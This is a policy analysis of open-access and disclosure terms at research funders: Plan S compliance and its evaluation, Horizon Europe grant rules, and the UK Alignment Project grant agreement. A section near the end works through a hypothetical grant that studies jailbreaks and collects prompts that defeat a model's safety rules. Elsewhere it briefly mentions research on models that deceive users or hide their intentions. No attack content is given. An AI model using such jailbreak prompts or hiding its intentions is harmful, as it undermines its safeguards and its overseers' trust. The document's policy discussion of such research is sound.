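The ninth principle commits funders to monitor compliance and "sanction non-compliant beneficiaries/grantees". It doesn't specify penalties, so each member is limited to those its own grant terms allow. Wellcome, for example, was withholding grant payments over missing papers years before Plan S. The coalition does not seem to have published figures on sanctions, and it is unclear whether members have imposed any under the plan.

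The coalition's members may hesitate to be strict with researchers because they compete for good ones. In July 2020 one London funder held a workshop on its forthcoming policy for academics in the social sciences and humanities. When discussion turned to new publishing platforms that would replace traditional journals, many of the academics threatened to tell their students to apply for money elsewhere, though apparently nobody withdrew an application.

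Monitoring is also difficult. One expert told de Castro and colleagues that the funders had not done "a great job" of monitoring their own policies. A funder must first find its papers, but only about a quarter of the publications in Crossref, a large registry of publication records, include funding information. The funder must then work out which papers its policy covers, and de Castro and colleagues found that members had chosen three different starting points.

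| What the new policy applied to | Likely wait before the first papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from new funding calls | About two years | Polish and Dutch national funders |
| Newly awarded grants | About one year | Austrian Science Fund |
| Newly submitted manuscripts | A few months | UKRI |

Just under half the members chose to apply Plan S only to grants from new funding calls, the slowest option. A paper published in 2022 could therefore be funded by a coalition member and still fall outside Plan S. Any compliance rate that counts all of a funder's papers mixes researchers who ignored the rule with those who didn't have to follow it.

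With that caution, four members supplied cOAlition S with figures for articles published in 2024.

| Funder | Articles | Free to read | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute (US) | 477 | 97% | 90% |
| Gates Foundation (US) | 3,479 | 90% | 82% |
| UKRI | 28,398 | 87% | 72% |
| Dutch Research Council | 5,616 | 90% | 69% |

To comply fully, a paper must be free to read on publication and carry an open licence. Roughly a fifth of the Dutch papers were free to read but missed at least one of these conditions. The figures in the last column are approximate. The Dutch funder had no list of the articles published under transformative arrangements, so it counted every hybrid article with a CC BY licence as one of them, and UKRI warned that its 2024 data were probably incomplete.

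The coalition also tracks free access across all its members, using the commercial database Dimensions. The share of their articles that anyone could read rose from 73 per cent in 2021 to 82 per cent in 2024. Worldwide, the share was 56 per cent in 2022 and 53 per cent in 2024. The coalition counted each year's articles in December or early January, when many papers with a 12-month embargo would still have been closed, so some of the rise may reflect shorter delays. Its members were already ahead of the world average at the start, and these figures can't show what they would have achieved without Plan S.

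### Measuring the difference Plan S made

The coalition commissioned de Castro and colleagues, who work with the consultancy scidecode, to estimate that counterfactual effect. The European Union paid for the study, which used difference-in-differences, a method economists often apply when a policy affects some people and not others.

The researchers measured how much the open-access share grew among papers from coalition funders after the policy began, then subtracted the growth among papers from other funders over the same period. In their example, the share rises by 8 percentage points at the coalition's funders and by 10 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of Plan S is minus 2 points, even though open access increased in both groups. The subtraction is meant to remove changes that would have happened anyway. It works only if the share would have grown by the same amount in both groups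 without the policy.

A statistical model fitted to individual papers estimates the probability that a paper is open access from whether it appeared before or after the policy started, which funder supported it, and whether it both appeared after the start and had a coalition funder. The last of these gives the effect of Plan S. The model adjusts for lasting differences between funders, and its margins of error allow for similarity among papers in the same journal.

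They compared papers from 2015–2020 with papers from 2021–2023, and moved the dividing line to 2022 for two funders that started late, UKRI and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The funders fell into three groups:

- **Coalition funders:** the Austrian, Dutch and Polish national funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and UKRI.
- **Control group:** national funders in Chile, China and New Zealand, which had little or no connection with Plan S.
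- **Comparison group:** the German Research Foundation, the Flemish funder FWO and the US National Cancer Institute, which had not joined but had policies that the researchers considered similar.

The comparison group grew fastest. If Plan S had worked and its influence had spread, that group's growth should have fallen between that of the other two. The table gives the results for whole groups of funders.

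| Type of open access | Coalition against control group | Coalition against comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All types | No significant gain | Slightly smaller rise |
| Open-access journals | No significant difference | Smaller rise |
| Hybrid journals | Larger rise | Smaller rise |
| Repositories | Weaker | Weaker |

Only hybrid open access grew more at the coalition's funders than in the control group. The apparent decline in repository open access is hard to interpret because the database classes a paper as "gold" or "hybrid" once the journal's own version is free, even if a repository also has the manuscript. Some of the decline must come from papers that moved into those categories.

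The researchers also compared individual funders and found that Poland's National Science Centre made the clearest progress, with its share of closed papers falling from 42.3 to 25 per cent. Several coalition funders also did better than the Flemish funder and the US National Cancer Institute. Hybrid publishing grew faster at the German Research Foundation than at any of these funders, and that growth accounts for most of the coalition's weak results relative to the comparison group.

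### How much the result can bear

De Castro and colleagues think their method underestimates the effect of Plan S, mainly because most coalition funders had little room to improve. These funders' open-access rates were regularly above 80 per cent before the policy began, and it is harder to go from 85 to 90 per cent than from 45 to 50. The objection is serious because it means the groups would probably not have grown at the same pace without Plan S. The Polish result seems to support it, since Poland started lowest of the five and gained the most.

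Yet Poland is weaker evidence for Plan S than it looks. Its funder applied the policy only to grants from new calls, so the policy would have covered few papers before the end of 2022. Most of the Polish papers from 2021–2023 probably came from grants with older terms. Some authors may have switched to open access before they had to, but agreements with publishers or a general shift towards open access could explain much of the improvement.

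The same delay affects the Dutch figures, and UKRI's policy covered only manuscripts submitted from April 2022. Many of the papers the researchers tested were therefore not yet covered by the rule, which would hide part of any real effect. They recommend repeating the study in five to ten years. More of the papers will be covered by then, but funders without similar rules may be harder to find.

One large funder also dominates each group. UKRI supported more papers than the other four coalition funders combined, while China's national funder dominates the control group and Germany's dominates the comparison group. The pooled results therefore come close to comparing Britain with China and then with Germany. The model does not correct for the subjects these funders support, although biomedical researchers and historians publish very differently.

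Germany also shows why the effects of agreements with publishers are hard to separate from those of Plan S. Its main funder is not in the coalition, but its universities and research institutes negotiated national deals with large publishers through a project called DEAL. An international campaign, OA2020, was promoting such deals before Plan S existed, and the coalition later began working with it. The study therefore can't show how much of the growth in hybrid open access is due to each.

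The study's definition of open access is another difficulty. Its main measure counted any paper that was free to read when the researchers obtained their data, in December 2023 and January 2024. A manuscript from 2018 that had spent a year under embargo counted the same as a paper from 2022 that was free on its first day. The measure also included papers that publishers had made free without an open licence. Plan S was supposed to end embargoes and require open licences, and it could have succeeded at both without raising the total.

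This could also have made the coalition look better in one comparison. The National Cancer Institute is part of NIH, which still allowed a 12-month delay, so some of its papers from 2023 would have been closed when the researchers collected their data.

The study gives no good evidence that Plan S increased the overall share of papers that were free to read, but it is not sensitive enough to rule out a modest effect, especially on how soon papers became free.

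The second half of the evaluation is more favourable. It draws on interviews with about 35 people, mostly librarians, negotiators, publishers and other specialists. Representatives of university consortia invariably said Plan S's main achievement was that it had "brought publishers to the negotiating table". Others said it had made university leaders take open access seriously. The interviewees were well placed to notice such changes, but many work to promote open access, and they couldn't know how negotiations would have gone without Plan S. The evaluators also concluded that most researchers were largely unaware of Plan S.

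cOAlition S (2024) emphasised the interview findings when it announced the study. It mentioned that a full quantitative assessment might be premature, but left out the actual result. Pulse49's *Plan S* (2024), a blog post from the company that did the work, was more direct: most of the growth had been in hybrid journals, and the agreements behind it had benefited large commercial publishers and wealthier institutions.

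### The argument over publication charges

Critics warned from the beginning that Plan S would benefit commercial publishers. The plan doesn't favour any business model, but in practice authors relied heavily on paid routes. Hybrid articles grew from about a quarter of the coalition's output in 2021 to 35 per cent in 2024, while the share that was free to read only through repositories roughly halved. Of the fully compliant papers in 2024, transformative arrangements accounted for 65 per cent at the Dutch funder and 58 per cent at UKRI.

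Transformative agreements solved some practical problems. A university could pay one annual bill instead of hundreds of separate charges. Researchers without grants could publish open access too, which helped the humanities and social sciences most. One university's open-access lead told de Castro and colleagues that some deals had cut the institution's total costs by 8 per cent.

Most of the journals did not become fully open access, however. In 2024, Jisc, which negotiates for UK universities, calculated that the largest commercial publishers would need about 70 years to convert their journals at their current pace. Universities that depend on these agreements find it hard to leave them, and poorer countries have fewer such agreements. Some research teams now choose their corresponding author, who deals with the journal, according to whose institution can pay.

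The coalition accepts much of this criticism. In the 2024 review, its then director, Johan Rooryck, acknowledged that people increasingly questioned this path for "locking in expensive and inequitable publishing models". The coalition had announced in January 2023 that it would stop funding transformative arrangements after 2024, but individual members may still take part where this is national strategy. Many universities also pay for these agreements and will probably keep doing so. The funders' withdrawal may therefore have more effect on who pays than on how journals operate.

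Some members have gone further on their own. In January 2025, Wellcome stopped letting universities spend its open-access grants on these agreements. The Gates Foundation no longer pays publication charges and uses the money to support other kinds of publishing. Its decision is a useful test of one option NIH is considering for its own grants, because 74 per cent of the foundation's fully compliant papers in 2024 appeared in open-access journals, many of which charge authors.

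The first results will be hard to judge. Karatzia reports that the coalition left its usual open-access rates out of the 2025 review while it reconsiders what to measure. In April 2025 the coalition closed a service that let libraries and funders compare journals' prices and services, because too few publishers contributed data and too few people used it.

### A looser coalition

cOAlition S (2025) announced a new strategy for 2026–2030 that November. It keeps full and immediate open access as a goal but relies less on grant conditions. cOAlition S now promises engagement "beyond mandates and funding conditions" and says that no single model can meet every need. It plans to support preprints, diamond journals and a system called "publish, review, curate", in which authors post a paper before experts review it publicly.

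The strategy claims that members have largely achieved their original aim of making the research they fund free to read and reuse. The 2024 figures support this fairly well for free reading, but less well for reuse and immediate access, since more than a quarter of UKRI's papers did not comply fully.

Members already differ in what they ask of researchers. In 2025 Portugal's national funder began to require immediate deposit even for papers behind a paywall. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute announced that its scientists must post a preprint and then a revised version. When it reviews their work, it will generally use a preprint that the scientist chooses rather than the journal article. This gives researchers a reason to share early besides avoiding a penalty, and puts into practice the coalition's promise to ignore a journal's prestige.

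Nine members have also agreed to help fund Open Research Europe, a publishing platform set up by the European Commission that charges authors nothing. The partners planned to relaunch it in autumn 2026 and open it to researchers from their own countries, whether or not they have EU grants.

The coalition is reviewing the ten principles in 2026 under a new director, Curt Rice, and plans to develop better ways to monitor its members' policies. Each of its 28 funders would still have to adopt any new rules, and their different starting dates have already shown that a common policy can take a long time to reach researchers.

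## Open-science terms in Horizon Europe grants

The European Commission belongs to cOAlition S and applies Plan S through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027. Mediafax's *UE pregătește 175 de miliarde de euro pentru cercetare și inovare* puts the programme's budget at €95.5 billion. Grant terms come from a template, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), or model grant agreement. The EU has every grantee sign the agreement, whereas NIH binds a university when it draws money. Many grants go to a consortium of universities, companies or other bodies that carry out one project.

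Article 17 of the agreement requires grantees to promote their results, and an annex contains the detailed rules. These rules cover more than NIH's public access policy but also give grantees more reasons to keep things closed.

### Papers and other results

The broadest duty is to make results public "as soon as feasible". Results include any data, know-how or information that the project produces. The duty applies even if nobody writes a paper, so it is a kind of results-reporting duty, though much looser than NIH's rule for clinical trials. The agreement sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require teams to register their experiments. Grantees can also withhold results because of intellectual property, security rules or "legitimate interests". The Commission would struggle to prove that a team had waited too long to disclose a failed experiment.

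The duties are more exact for peer-reviewed publications:

- By the time of publication, the grantee must deposit the accepted manuscript or the published version in a trusted repository.
- Readers must get free access immediately, under a CC BY licence or an equivalent. Books may carry a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations.
- The repository must give information about any data, software or other tools that a reader would need to check the conclusions.
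- Authors or their institutions must keep enough rights to do all this.
- The paper's record must be free to reuse and include persistent identifiers for the paper and its authors, and for the grant if possible.

Authors cannot use an embargo to delay open access. *Webinar Q&A* (2024), a record of answers to grantees' questions, adds that when a journal puts a paper online before printing it, the online date counts as the publication date. A free copy on the journal's website is not enough, because the grant agreement also requires a deposit in a repository. Grantees can use the EU Open Research Repository for this, according to *Open science in Horizon Europe*.

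The agreement refers to publications rather than journals, so it should cover peer-reviewed conference papers, which mostly fall outside the NIH policy. This makes the agreement a better fit for computer science than the NIH policy.

Authors carry much of the legal burden, as they do with rights retention under Plan S. Politecnico di Torino warns its researchers to learn their obligations before they sign any publishing contract. An author who has already signed away the rights may be unable to comply without the publisher's permission.

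The EU pays publication fees only for fully open-access venues, according to the University of Trento's staff guidance, *OpenScience obligations Horizon Europe* (2024). An author may still publish in a hybrid journal, but must either deposit the manuscript without paying a fee or pay the fee from other funds.

Under the rule on tools, if a paper's conclusions depend on a company's software, the authors must name the software but don't have to give anyone access to it. A particular funding call can also require access to whatever a reader needs to validate the paper, as long as this respects the grantee's legitimate interests.

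### When a team may close its data

Each team writes a data management plan, which the *Horizon Europe Open Science Guide* says is due by the project's sixth month, and keeps it up to date. In it, the team sets its own deadlines for depositing and opening its data. The European Commission adds only that grantees must act "as soon as possible", whereas NIH sets the end of the award as the latest date.

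The plan follows the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". In practice, open access is the default and a team that wants an exception has to explain it. The agreement names these grounds:

- the grantee's legitimate interests, including plans to sell or license what it has made;
- the EU's competitive interests;
- the grantee's other duties under the agreement, which include protecting personal data and handling classified information properly.

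The list is not exhaustive, since the agreement also accepts "any other constraints". These grounds are wider than those in NIH's data policy.

The grantee makes the decision and records the reason in the plan. It doesn't need the Commission's approval first, but the Commission can examine the decision later in a project review, with help from outside experts. The open-science terms don't require the grantee to publish the plan, so an outsider may learn that a dataset is closed without learning why.

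The exceptions apply only to open access, so a team that closes a dataset still has a duty to deposit it in a repository. The team should also publish a description with an identifier, the authors' names and any embargo, but it can leave out details that would defeat the purpose of closing the data. Other researchers can then at least find out that the data exist, as they can with NIH's controlled-access repositories.

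Papers have no such exception. Any peer-reviewed paper from a grant must be free to read, so a team that wants to keep a finding private has to decide that before it publishes.

Openness also counts when the EU chooses whom to fund. Applicants describe how they will meet the compulsory practices and which recommended ones they will adopt, and reviewers consider this when they score a proposal's excellence. Unlike NIH's approach, this gives applicants a reason to promise more than the minimum, but the Commission still has to check that they keep those promises.

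### Commercial interests

Horizon Europe grantees must also make their best efforts to exploit their results, either themselves or through another organisation, for up to four years after the project ends. If nobody has exploited the results within a year of the project's end, the grantees must normally advertise them on an EU website, the Horizon Results Platform. They must also protect results, for instance with a patent, where this is possible and justified.

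These duties can delay publication, since an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent may lose the right to one. Partners in the same project can delay it too:

1. A grantee that plans to disclose results gives the other grantees at least 15 days' notice, with enough detail for them to judge the effects.
2. Any of them can object within 15 days of receiving the notice, if it can show that disclosure would significantly harm its legitimate interests.
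3. The grantee then cannot disclose the results until someone has taken appropriate steps to protect those interests.

Partners can agree on other time limits. The procedure applies to any public disclosure, so it should cover preprints as well as finished papers. A two-week wait is a change of habit in a field where researchers post work as soon as they have written it. A long dispute would matter much more, and the agreement sets no deadline for settling one.

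Even when grantees do not make their results public, they must give EU institutions free access to them for making and monitoring policy, though not for commercial use. The Commission also has a licence to publish non-sensitive reports that it receives from a project. It could therefore release an account of unsuccessful work even if the researchers never wrote a paper, but the licence does not require it to.

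### Sensitive and classified deliverables

A deliverable is an output the team has agreed to hand over, such as a report or software. The deliverable's status determines how widely the team may release it.

| Status | Rule on disclosure |
|---|---|
| No restriction | The team can publish after notifying its partners. The Commission can publish it too. |
| Marked sensitive in writing | The team may show it only to its staff and project partners who need it and owe a duty of confidentiality. The Commission may share it with other EU bodies. |
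| Sensitive, with a security recommendation that limits disclosure | The team needs written approval from the Commission before it discloses or publishes anything. |
| EU classified | The team follows EU secrecy rules and needs explicit written approval before any outsider sees it. |

Ordinary sensitive material stays confidential at least until a date fixed in the grant, unless the party that disclosed it agrees to an earlier release or a law requires one. The agreement lists no grounds for marking something sensitive, so a company could mark a trade secret or a university an awkward result, although reviewers can ask to see the material.

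Security recommendations and classification give the Commission more control, reversing the usual arrangement for data, in which the grantee decides and explains its decision afterwards. When work involves EU classified information, the Commission also requires subcontractors to be in the EU or in a country that has an agreement with the EU on protecting such information.

A funding call can also include a term for public emergencies. During an emergency, the Commission can then ask grantees to deposit any research output immediately and make it free to use. If this would harm a grantee's legitimate interests, the grantee can instead license the output to organisations that need it. The term applies for up to four years after the project ends, so the EU can obtain results it didn't know it would need when it signed the grant.

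### How the terms would apply to AI safety

To see the combined effect, suppose a university and a software company win a three-year grant to study how attackers get AI models to ignore their safety rules. They develop two defences, only one of which works, and collect prompts that defeat the company's model.

| Output | What the standard terms require | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
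| Conference paper on the successful defence | Deposit and free access by publication | The whole paper |
| Test data behind the paper | Deposit, with open access unless the team justifies closing the data | The data, or at least a description |
| Prompts that defeat the model | The same as for other data | Probably a description |
| The company's model | Information about it, if readers need it to check the paper | Which model it was, but not the model itself |
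| The failed defence | Disclosure "as soon as feasible" and deposit of its data | Possibly just a dataset |
| A report marked sensitive | Delivery to the Commission | Nothing while it stays confidential |

The prompts are the hardest case because other safety researchers could use them to test their own defences, but attackers could use them too. The agreement doesn't list the risk of misuse as a reason to close data, though the team could plausibly treat it as one of the "other constraints". Without a security recommendation, the team would make that judgment itself. It could also deposit the prompts in a repository that only approved researchers can access.

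The company has a different reason to want secrecy, since the prompts make its product look unsafe. It might object to the university's paper, claiming that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. The partners could settle the dispute by leaving out the model's name or delaying publication until the company had fixed the weakness. Either might be sensible, but the public would learn less about the product, or learn it later.

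The failed defence would be the easiest result to lose. Its data should end up in a repository, but readers might not realise that the data came from a failed defence. The Commission would know more than the public because grantees describe their work in regular reports, and it could also ask for the results when it makes AI policy.

### What a breach can cost

Under the European Commission's grant agreement, a grantee that breaks the open-science rules may lose part of its grant. The Commission can make this reduction at the final payment or afterwards. It sets the amount separately for each grantee, in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the grantee has 30 days to respond.

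Unlike NIH, the Commission can penalise a grantee after a project has ended, by recalculating what the grantee was owed and recovering the difference. Repeated serious breaches in one EU grant can also lead to reductions in the grantee's other EU grants. However, each grant sets a time limit for the Commission to start an audit or review, so a breach involving a paper published long after the project may go unpenalised.

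Reducing a grant takes more work than holding the next instalment. The article on open science allows a reduction for any breach, but the article that governs reductions refers to "serious" breaches, and a single late deposit might not qualify. Officials would have to decide how serious a missing paper is and justify the size of the reduction. NIH's hold is automatic, so its officials don't have to make either decision.

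The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a guide for grantees, records that the Commission added notes on grant reductions in May 2024, the fourth year of Horizon Europe. Until then, grantees had less official explanation of how these reductions would work.

The ban on hybrid fees is simpler to enforce. The Commission must reject ineligible costs, so it can refuse the fee without deciding whether the breach was serious. This works when grantees claim their actual costs. In a lump-sum grant, they receive an agreed amount for completing the work and do not have to record what they spent, so an official might never see the fee.

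### The record under Horizon 2020

The best compliance figures come from Horizon 2020, the programme that preceded Horizon Europe. *Monitoring the open access policy of Horizon 2020* (European Commission, 2021) reports how far grantees followed the rules on papers and data. The table combines figures from its executive summary with others from UNU-MERIT, one of the three organisations that carried out the study.

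| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers from 2014 that were free to read | 65% |
| Papers from 2019 that were free to read | 86% |
| Papers free to read, average for the programme | 83% |
| Deposited datasets whose record had an identifier and a link to the file | about 39% |
| Deposited datasets whose file could be fetched through the link | about 32% |

The 83 per cent average for papers happens to match NIH's rate for 2008–2013, but it counts all free papers, not only those in a repository. SwissCore's *Success for Open Access under H2020* reports that more than half of the free Horizon 2020 papers were in open-access journals and the rest were in repositories, so the average doesn't show how many grantees met the separate duty to deposit. According to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, rates ranged from 88 per cent in medicine and health to 82.8 per cent in the natural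 sciences.

infoDOCKET's *83% of European Commission’s H2020 Programme Scientific Publications are Openly Accessible* quotes the study's conclusion that the Commission cannot monitor the specific terms of its policy from grantees' reports alone. This limits the threat of a grant reduction, since officials can't punish breaches they don't know about. Checking whether a paper is free is easy, but they also need to know when it became free, which licence it carries and whether a copy is in a repository. Horizon Europe's requirement for identifiers and licence details in each record should make these checks easier.

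The Commission ranked 12th of the 47 funders compared, although the study places it at the forefront worldwide and credits its leadership for the high rate. The rise from 65 to 86 per cent took place while other funders and journals were also moving towards open access, so it doesn't show how much the EU's rules contributed.

Price (2021), the librarian who posted the study's findings, lists two further effects: grantees learned about open science by having to practise it, and other European funders adopted similar policies. If the Commission did influence other funders, a comparison with them would understate its policy's effect. The same problem affects attempts to measure the effect of Plan S.

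Data sharing was much less successful. The study tested only datasets that grantees had deposited, so the figures leave out any that they never put in a repository. Some files may have been unavailable for good reasons, because Horizon 2020 also allowed teams to restrict access. Those restrictions explain the missing identifiers and links less well, since a team can describe a restricted dataset publicly. Many grantees seem to have deposited their data without making it easy to find.

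### Opting out of open data

Horizon 2020 tested its rules on data through the Open Research Data Pilot. OpenAIRE, which advises researchers on open science, says the pilot covered only some research areas in 2014–2016, though other projects could volunteer. From 2017 every project took part unless it opted out.

A project could opt out when it applied, during grant preparation, or later by amending the agreement. It could also stay in the pilot and keep individual datasets closed, recording the reasons in its data management plan, according to the Austrian funding agency FFG. EPFL's *Open Research Data* adds that projects had to give reasons for opting out but that reviewers did not mark them down for it.

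Horizon Europe has no equivalent way for a whole project to opt out of the data rules. A team can keep all of its data closed with a justification, but it must write a plan for the data, manage them responsibly and deposit them. This design is better for a funder that wants to learn what its grantees are withholding, because a reason given for a particular dataset is easier to question than a general statement that the project can't share.

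Timothy Austin, a researcher at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, analysed the pilot with colleagues from a Belgian consultancy. They concluded that flexibility and a focus on data management might work better than rigid rules on openness, according to Research Professional News' *Analysis of Horizon 2020 open data pilot calls*. Austin is not fully independent, because the Commission ran the pilot. But many deposited datasets were in poor condition, which supports the emphasis on management, since a strict duty to deposit would not by itself have made them usable. Their condition gives less support to flexible deadlines, which also make it harder to tell when a team is late.

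### The programme after 2027

The Commission proposed the next Horizon Europe programme, for 2028–2034, in July 2025. In June 2026 the EU's member governments agreed a partial negotiating position in the Council, leaving the budget to be settled later. In *FBM Holzleitner* (OTS, 2026), Austria's research ministry welcomed the agreement and said it kept the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" alongside a new emphasis on strategic technologies and research security.

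The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules* reports that the Council wants measures to identify and reduce security risks, and wants one of the programme's main parts to support dual-use projects, which have both civilian and military applications, from the start. More projects would then probably have security reasons to restrict results, even if the open-science principle stayed in place. The current programme has already begun to move this way. In June 2026 the Commission updated the ethics section of its grant agreement for calls that allow dual-use research. By default, projects must still focus exclusively on civil applications.

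The Council also wants more lump sums and fewer reporting requirements. Researchers would welcome less paperwork, but lump sums would weaken the check on hybrid fees. Lighter reporting could make open access harder to monitor unless the Commission collects the information automatically from repositories and publication databases.

Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026, according to Innovation Post's *Horizon Europe 2028–2034*. Later that month, the full Parliament approved a mandate for negotiations with the Council. Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri* explains that this vote does not approve the programme or its budget. The Commission proposed a budget of €175 billion and Parliament wants €200 billion, while Mediafax puts the latest Council draft at about €158.2 billion. If the institutions agree in time,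 they could adopt the rules in 2027 for a start on 1 January 2028.

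## Disclosure terms in UK government AI safety grants

Every Horizon Europe grantee accepts the same basic open-science rules. The UK government's grants for AI safety research have no such common rules, and two of the public bodies that award them have handled disclosure very differently. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government, runs the Alignment Project, whose standard agreement neither requires grantees to publish their findings nor clearly forbids it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure, planned to give £18 million to a single organisation that would work in secure conditions and propose its own policy on what to release.

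### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The project funds research on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026. AISI had received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chosen 60. According to a government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the projects came from eight countries. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The announcement describes this sum as available, while the programme's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes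 it as awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

Four of the funders (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) build AI models or sell access to them. The only contribution the announcement specifies is OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only allows the project to support more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, however, each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

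Even if the companies funding the grants have no say in who receives them, their terms could affect what grantees disclose. A team that studies how models deceive users may find its best example in a funder's product. AISI's *How to apply* warns that other funders may issue different terms, so DSIT's agreement would determine whether the team could publish only if DSIT was paying for the project.

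AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, AISI said on its website that another such programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It therefore has time to revise its terms before a second round.

### What the standard agreement covers

DSIT publishes the agreement that its own grantees sign, and AISI tells applicants that they can't negotiate it. Six clauses in the agreement affect what happens to findings.

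| Clause | What it provides | Effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5, costs | A research grant can pay for publishing and publicising results | Makes publication affordable but not compulsory |
| 7, reporting | The grantee reports on its performance, normally every month | Informs DSIT, not the public |
| 12, confidentiality | The grantee needs written consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to DSIT | Could restrict papers that draw on AISI's own work |
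| 17, intellectual property | The grantee owns what it produces; DSIT may publish and reuse it to support other projects | Lets either of them release the work |
| 22, publicity | The grantee acknowledges DSIT in any material that refers to the project | Makes papers easier to trace |
| 23, default | DSIT can suspend, reduce or end the grant, or demand money back | Could enforce publication if another term required it |

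The confidentiality clause only stops grantees from disclosing confidential information "belonging to the Authority", which means DSIT. Clause 17 gives grantees all the rights in the material they produce, so the restriction does not cover every result of the project. A researcher could easily think it does, because the agreement defines confidential information as information that one party discloses to the other, including "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities".

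Together, the two clauses most naturally mean that grantees can publish their own findings without asking anyone. The agreement doesn't state this directly, and a lawyer might object that owning the rights in a report is not quite the same as owning the information in it. Adding a sentence that confirms the right to publish would remove the doubt.

Joint work is harder to classify. AISI offers each team an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project. If that expert shares unpublished test results or runs part of an experiment, some of the information in the team's paper may belong to DSIT, and the team would then need written consent to publish it. This could be common, since AISI's help is one of the programme's attractions.

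The agreement also defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publicity material from the grantee about the project or DSIT, but no clause uses the term. The definition may be left over from a template in which grantees needed approval for their publicity. Other parts of the document look unfinished too. Many cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist, and a drafting query to a member of staff is still visible beside the clause on default. The drafters probably adapted a general grant agreement and did not think of adding a rule on publishing findings, rather than deciding against one.

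### A possible deterrent to awkward findings

Under clause 23, DSIT can act against a grantee if one of the grantee's employees "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. The clause also covers dishonesty and negligence, and DSIT seems unlikely to use it against an honest paper. But AISI tests AI models for the government, and a grantee could discover that one of these tests misses the behaviour it is meant to detect. DSIT would decide whether publishing that finding brought the department into disrepute.

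A separate clause requires grantees to tell DSIT immediately about any event that could damage its reputation. Read broadly, this might require a team to warn DSIT before publishing a critical paper. DSIT can also end any grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason.

These clauses probably matter most to cautious university lawyers, who might advise a team to wait until the grant is over to publish. A delay of a few months would do little harm to most research. It could matter if the team has found a fault in a test that the government is still using, although the team would presumably tell AISI privately.

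### How a duty to publish could enter a grant

Individual grants may contain publication terms that the standard text lacks. Applicants must explain how they will disseminate their findings, and assessors consider the answer when scoring the proposal. The application then becomes an annex to the agreement. The other annexes take precedence if they conflict with it, but a promise to publish would be unlikely to conflict with them because the rest of the standard text has no rule on publication.

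Another annex lists the project's milestones and performance measures. DSIT leaves this list blank in the standard version, so a team's milestones could include submitting a paper or releasing code. DSIT can redefine the measures after a regular review, once it has considered any comments from the grantee. If a team failed to make satisfactory progress towards a milestone, DSIT could use its powers under clause 23.

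DSIT is well placed to enforce such a milestone while the project lasts. It normally pays monthly in arrears, and only once it is satisfied that the grantee has delivered the work. It can therefore withhold payment in any month, whereas NIH can typically withhold a grant's next instalment only once a year.

DSIT also loses its leverage much sooner. AISI recommended four to six months for the projects it funds directly, and peer review alone can take that long. A team could meet all of DSIT's requirements and still have no accepted paper when the last payment arrived. The team would then have to pay any publication charge itself, because the grant covers only costs paid during the funding period. DSIT can audit grantees for seven years after the agreement ends, but an auditor could object to a missing paper only if the agreement had required one.

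A team can complete its project without writing a paper. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants, lists papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as acceptable deliverables. A software tool may well be more useful than a paper, but other researchers benefit from it only if the team releases it.

### AISI's answers to applicants

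Several people asked what they would be allowed to publish. At a webinar in August 2025, one asked whether publications would need approval, given that the project had several funders. AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project. It advised applicants to check with their research sponsor, the AISI researcher assigned to them, "if they anticipate needing to publish results". The "if" is odd, since most academics would expect to publish.

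Another applicant asked how the project would make its outputs accessible to the public. According to the written answer, assessors look for clear and tangible outputs, and "no specific operational measures to ensure accessibility were given."

AISI told applicants that for-profit companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant, and that these projects might have extra conditions on commercial or sensitive information. An investor may want to keep a promising method secret until the company can patent or sell it. A duty to disclose the method would make the investment less attractive, so the coalition would have to choose between openness and some private money.

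Some restrictions are better decided case by case, because a proof about how learning algorithms behave carries different risks from a working method for getting a model to hide its intentions, and a single rule might handle one of them badly. But the funders could have made publication the default and negotiated exceptions. Without a default, outsiders can't tell whether a team that has published nothing had nothing to report, chose not to publish, or was asked not to by a funder.

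### What the government learns

At the end of a project, each team must submit a report to AISI on its findings, deliverables and impact. AISI uses the report to assess whether the team achieved what it agreed to, so it will learn about unsuccessful work even if nobody else does. This is a kind of results-reporting duty, but the report goes to the funder rather than the public.

In one of the 60 projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. AISI says the aim is to make training outcomes easier to predict, and eventually easier to steer towards safer models. If the method worked on small models but failed on larger ones, AISI would find out from the final report and could take it into account in its next grants. A team elsewhere with the same idea might spend a year rediscovering the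 failure unless the researchers published it or AISI passed it on.

DSIT could pass on a grantee's material, because Clause 17 gives it a permanent, worldwide licence to publish that material to support other projects. Sparing another team a failed experiment would seem to qualify. The licence resembles the one NIH relies on to post manuscripts, but NIH, unlike DSIT, runs a repository and requires deposits. DSIT's licence covers only material that the team produces during the funding period, which should include most progress reports but perhaps not a paper that the team writes afterwards.

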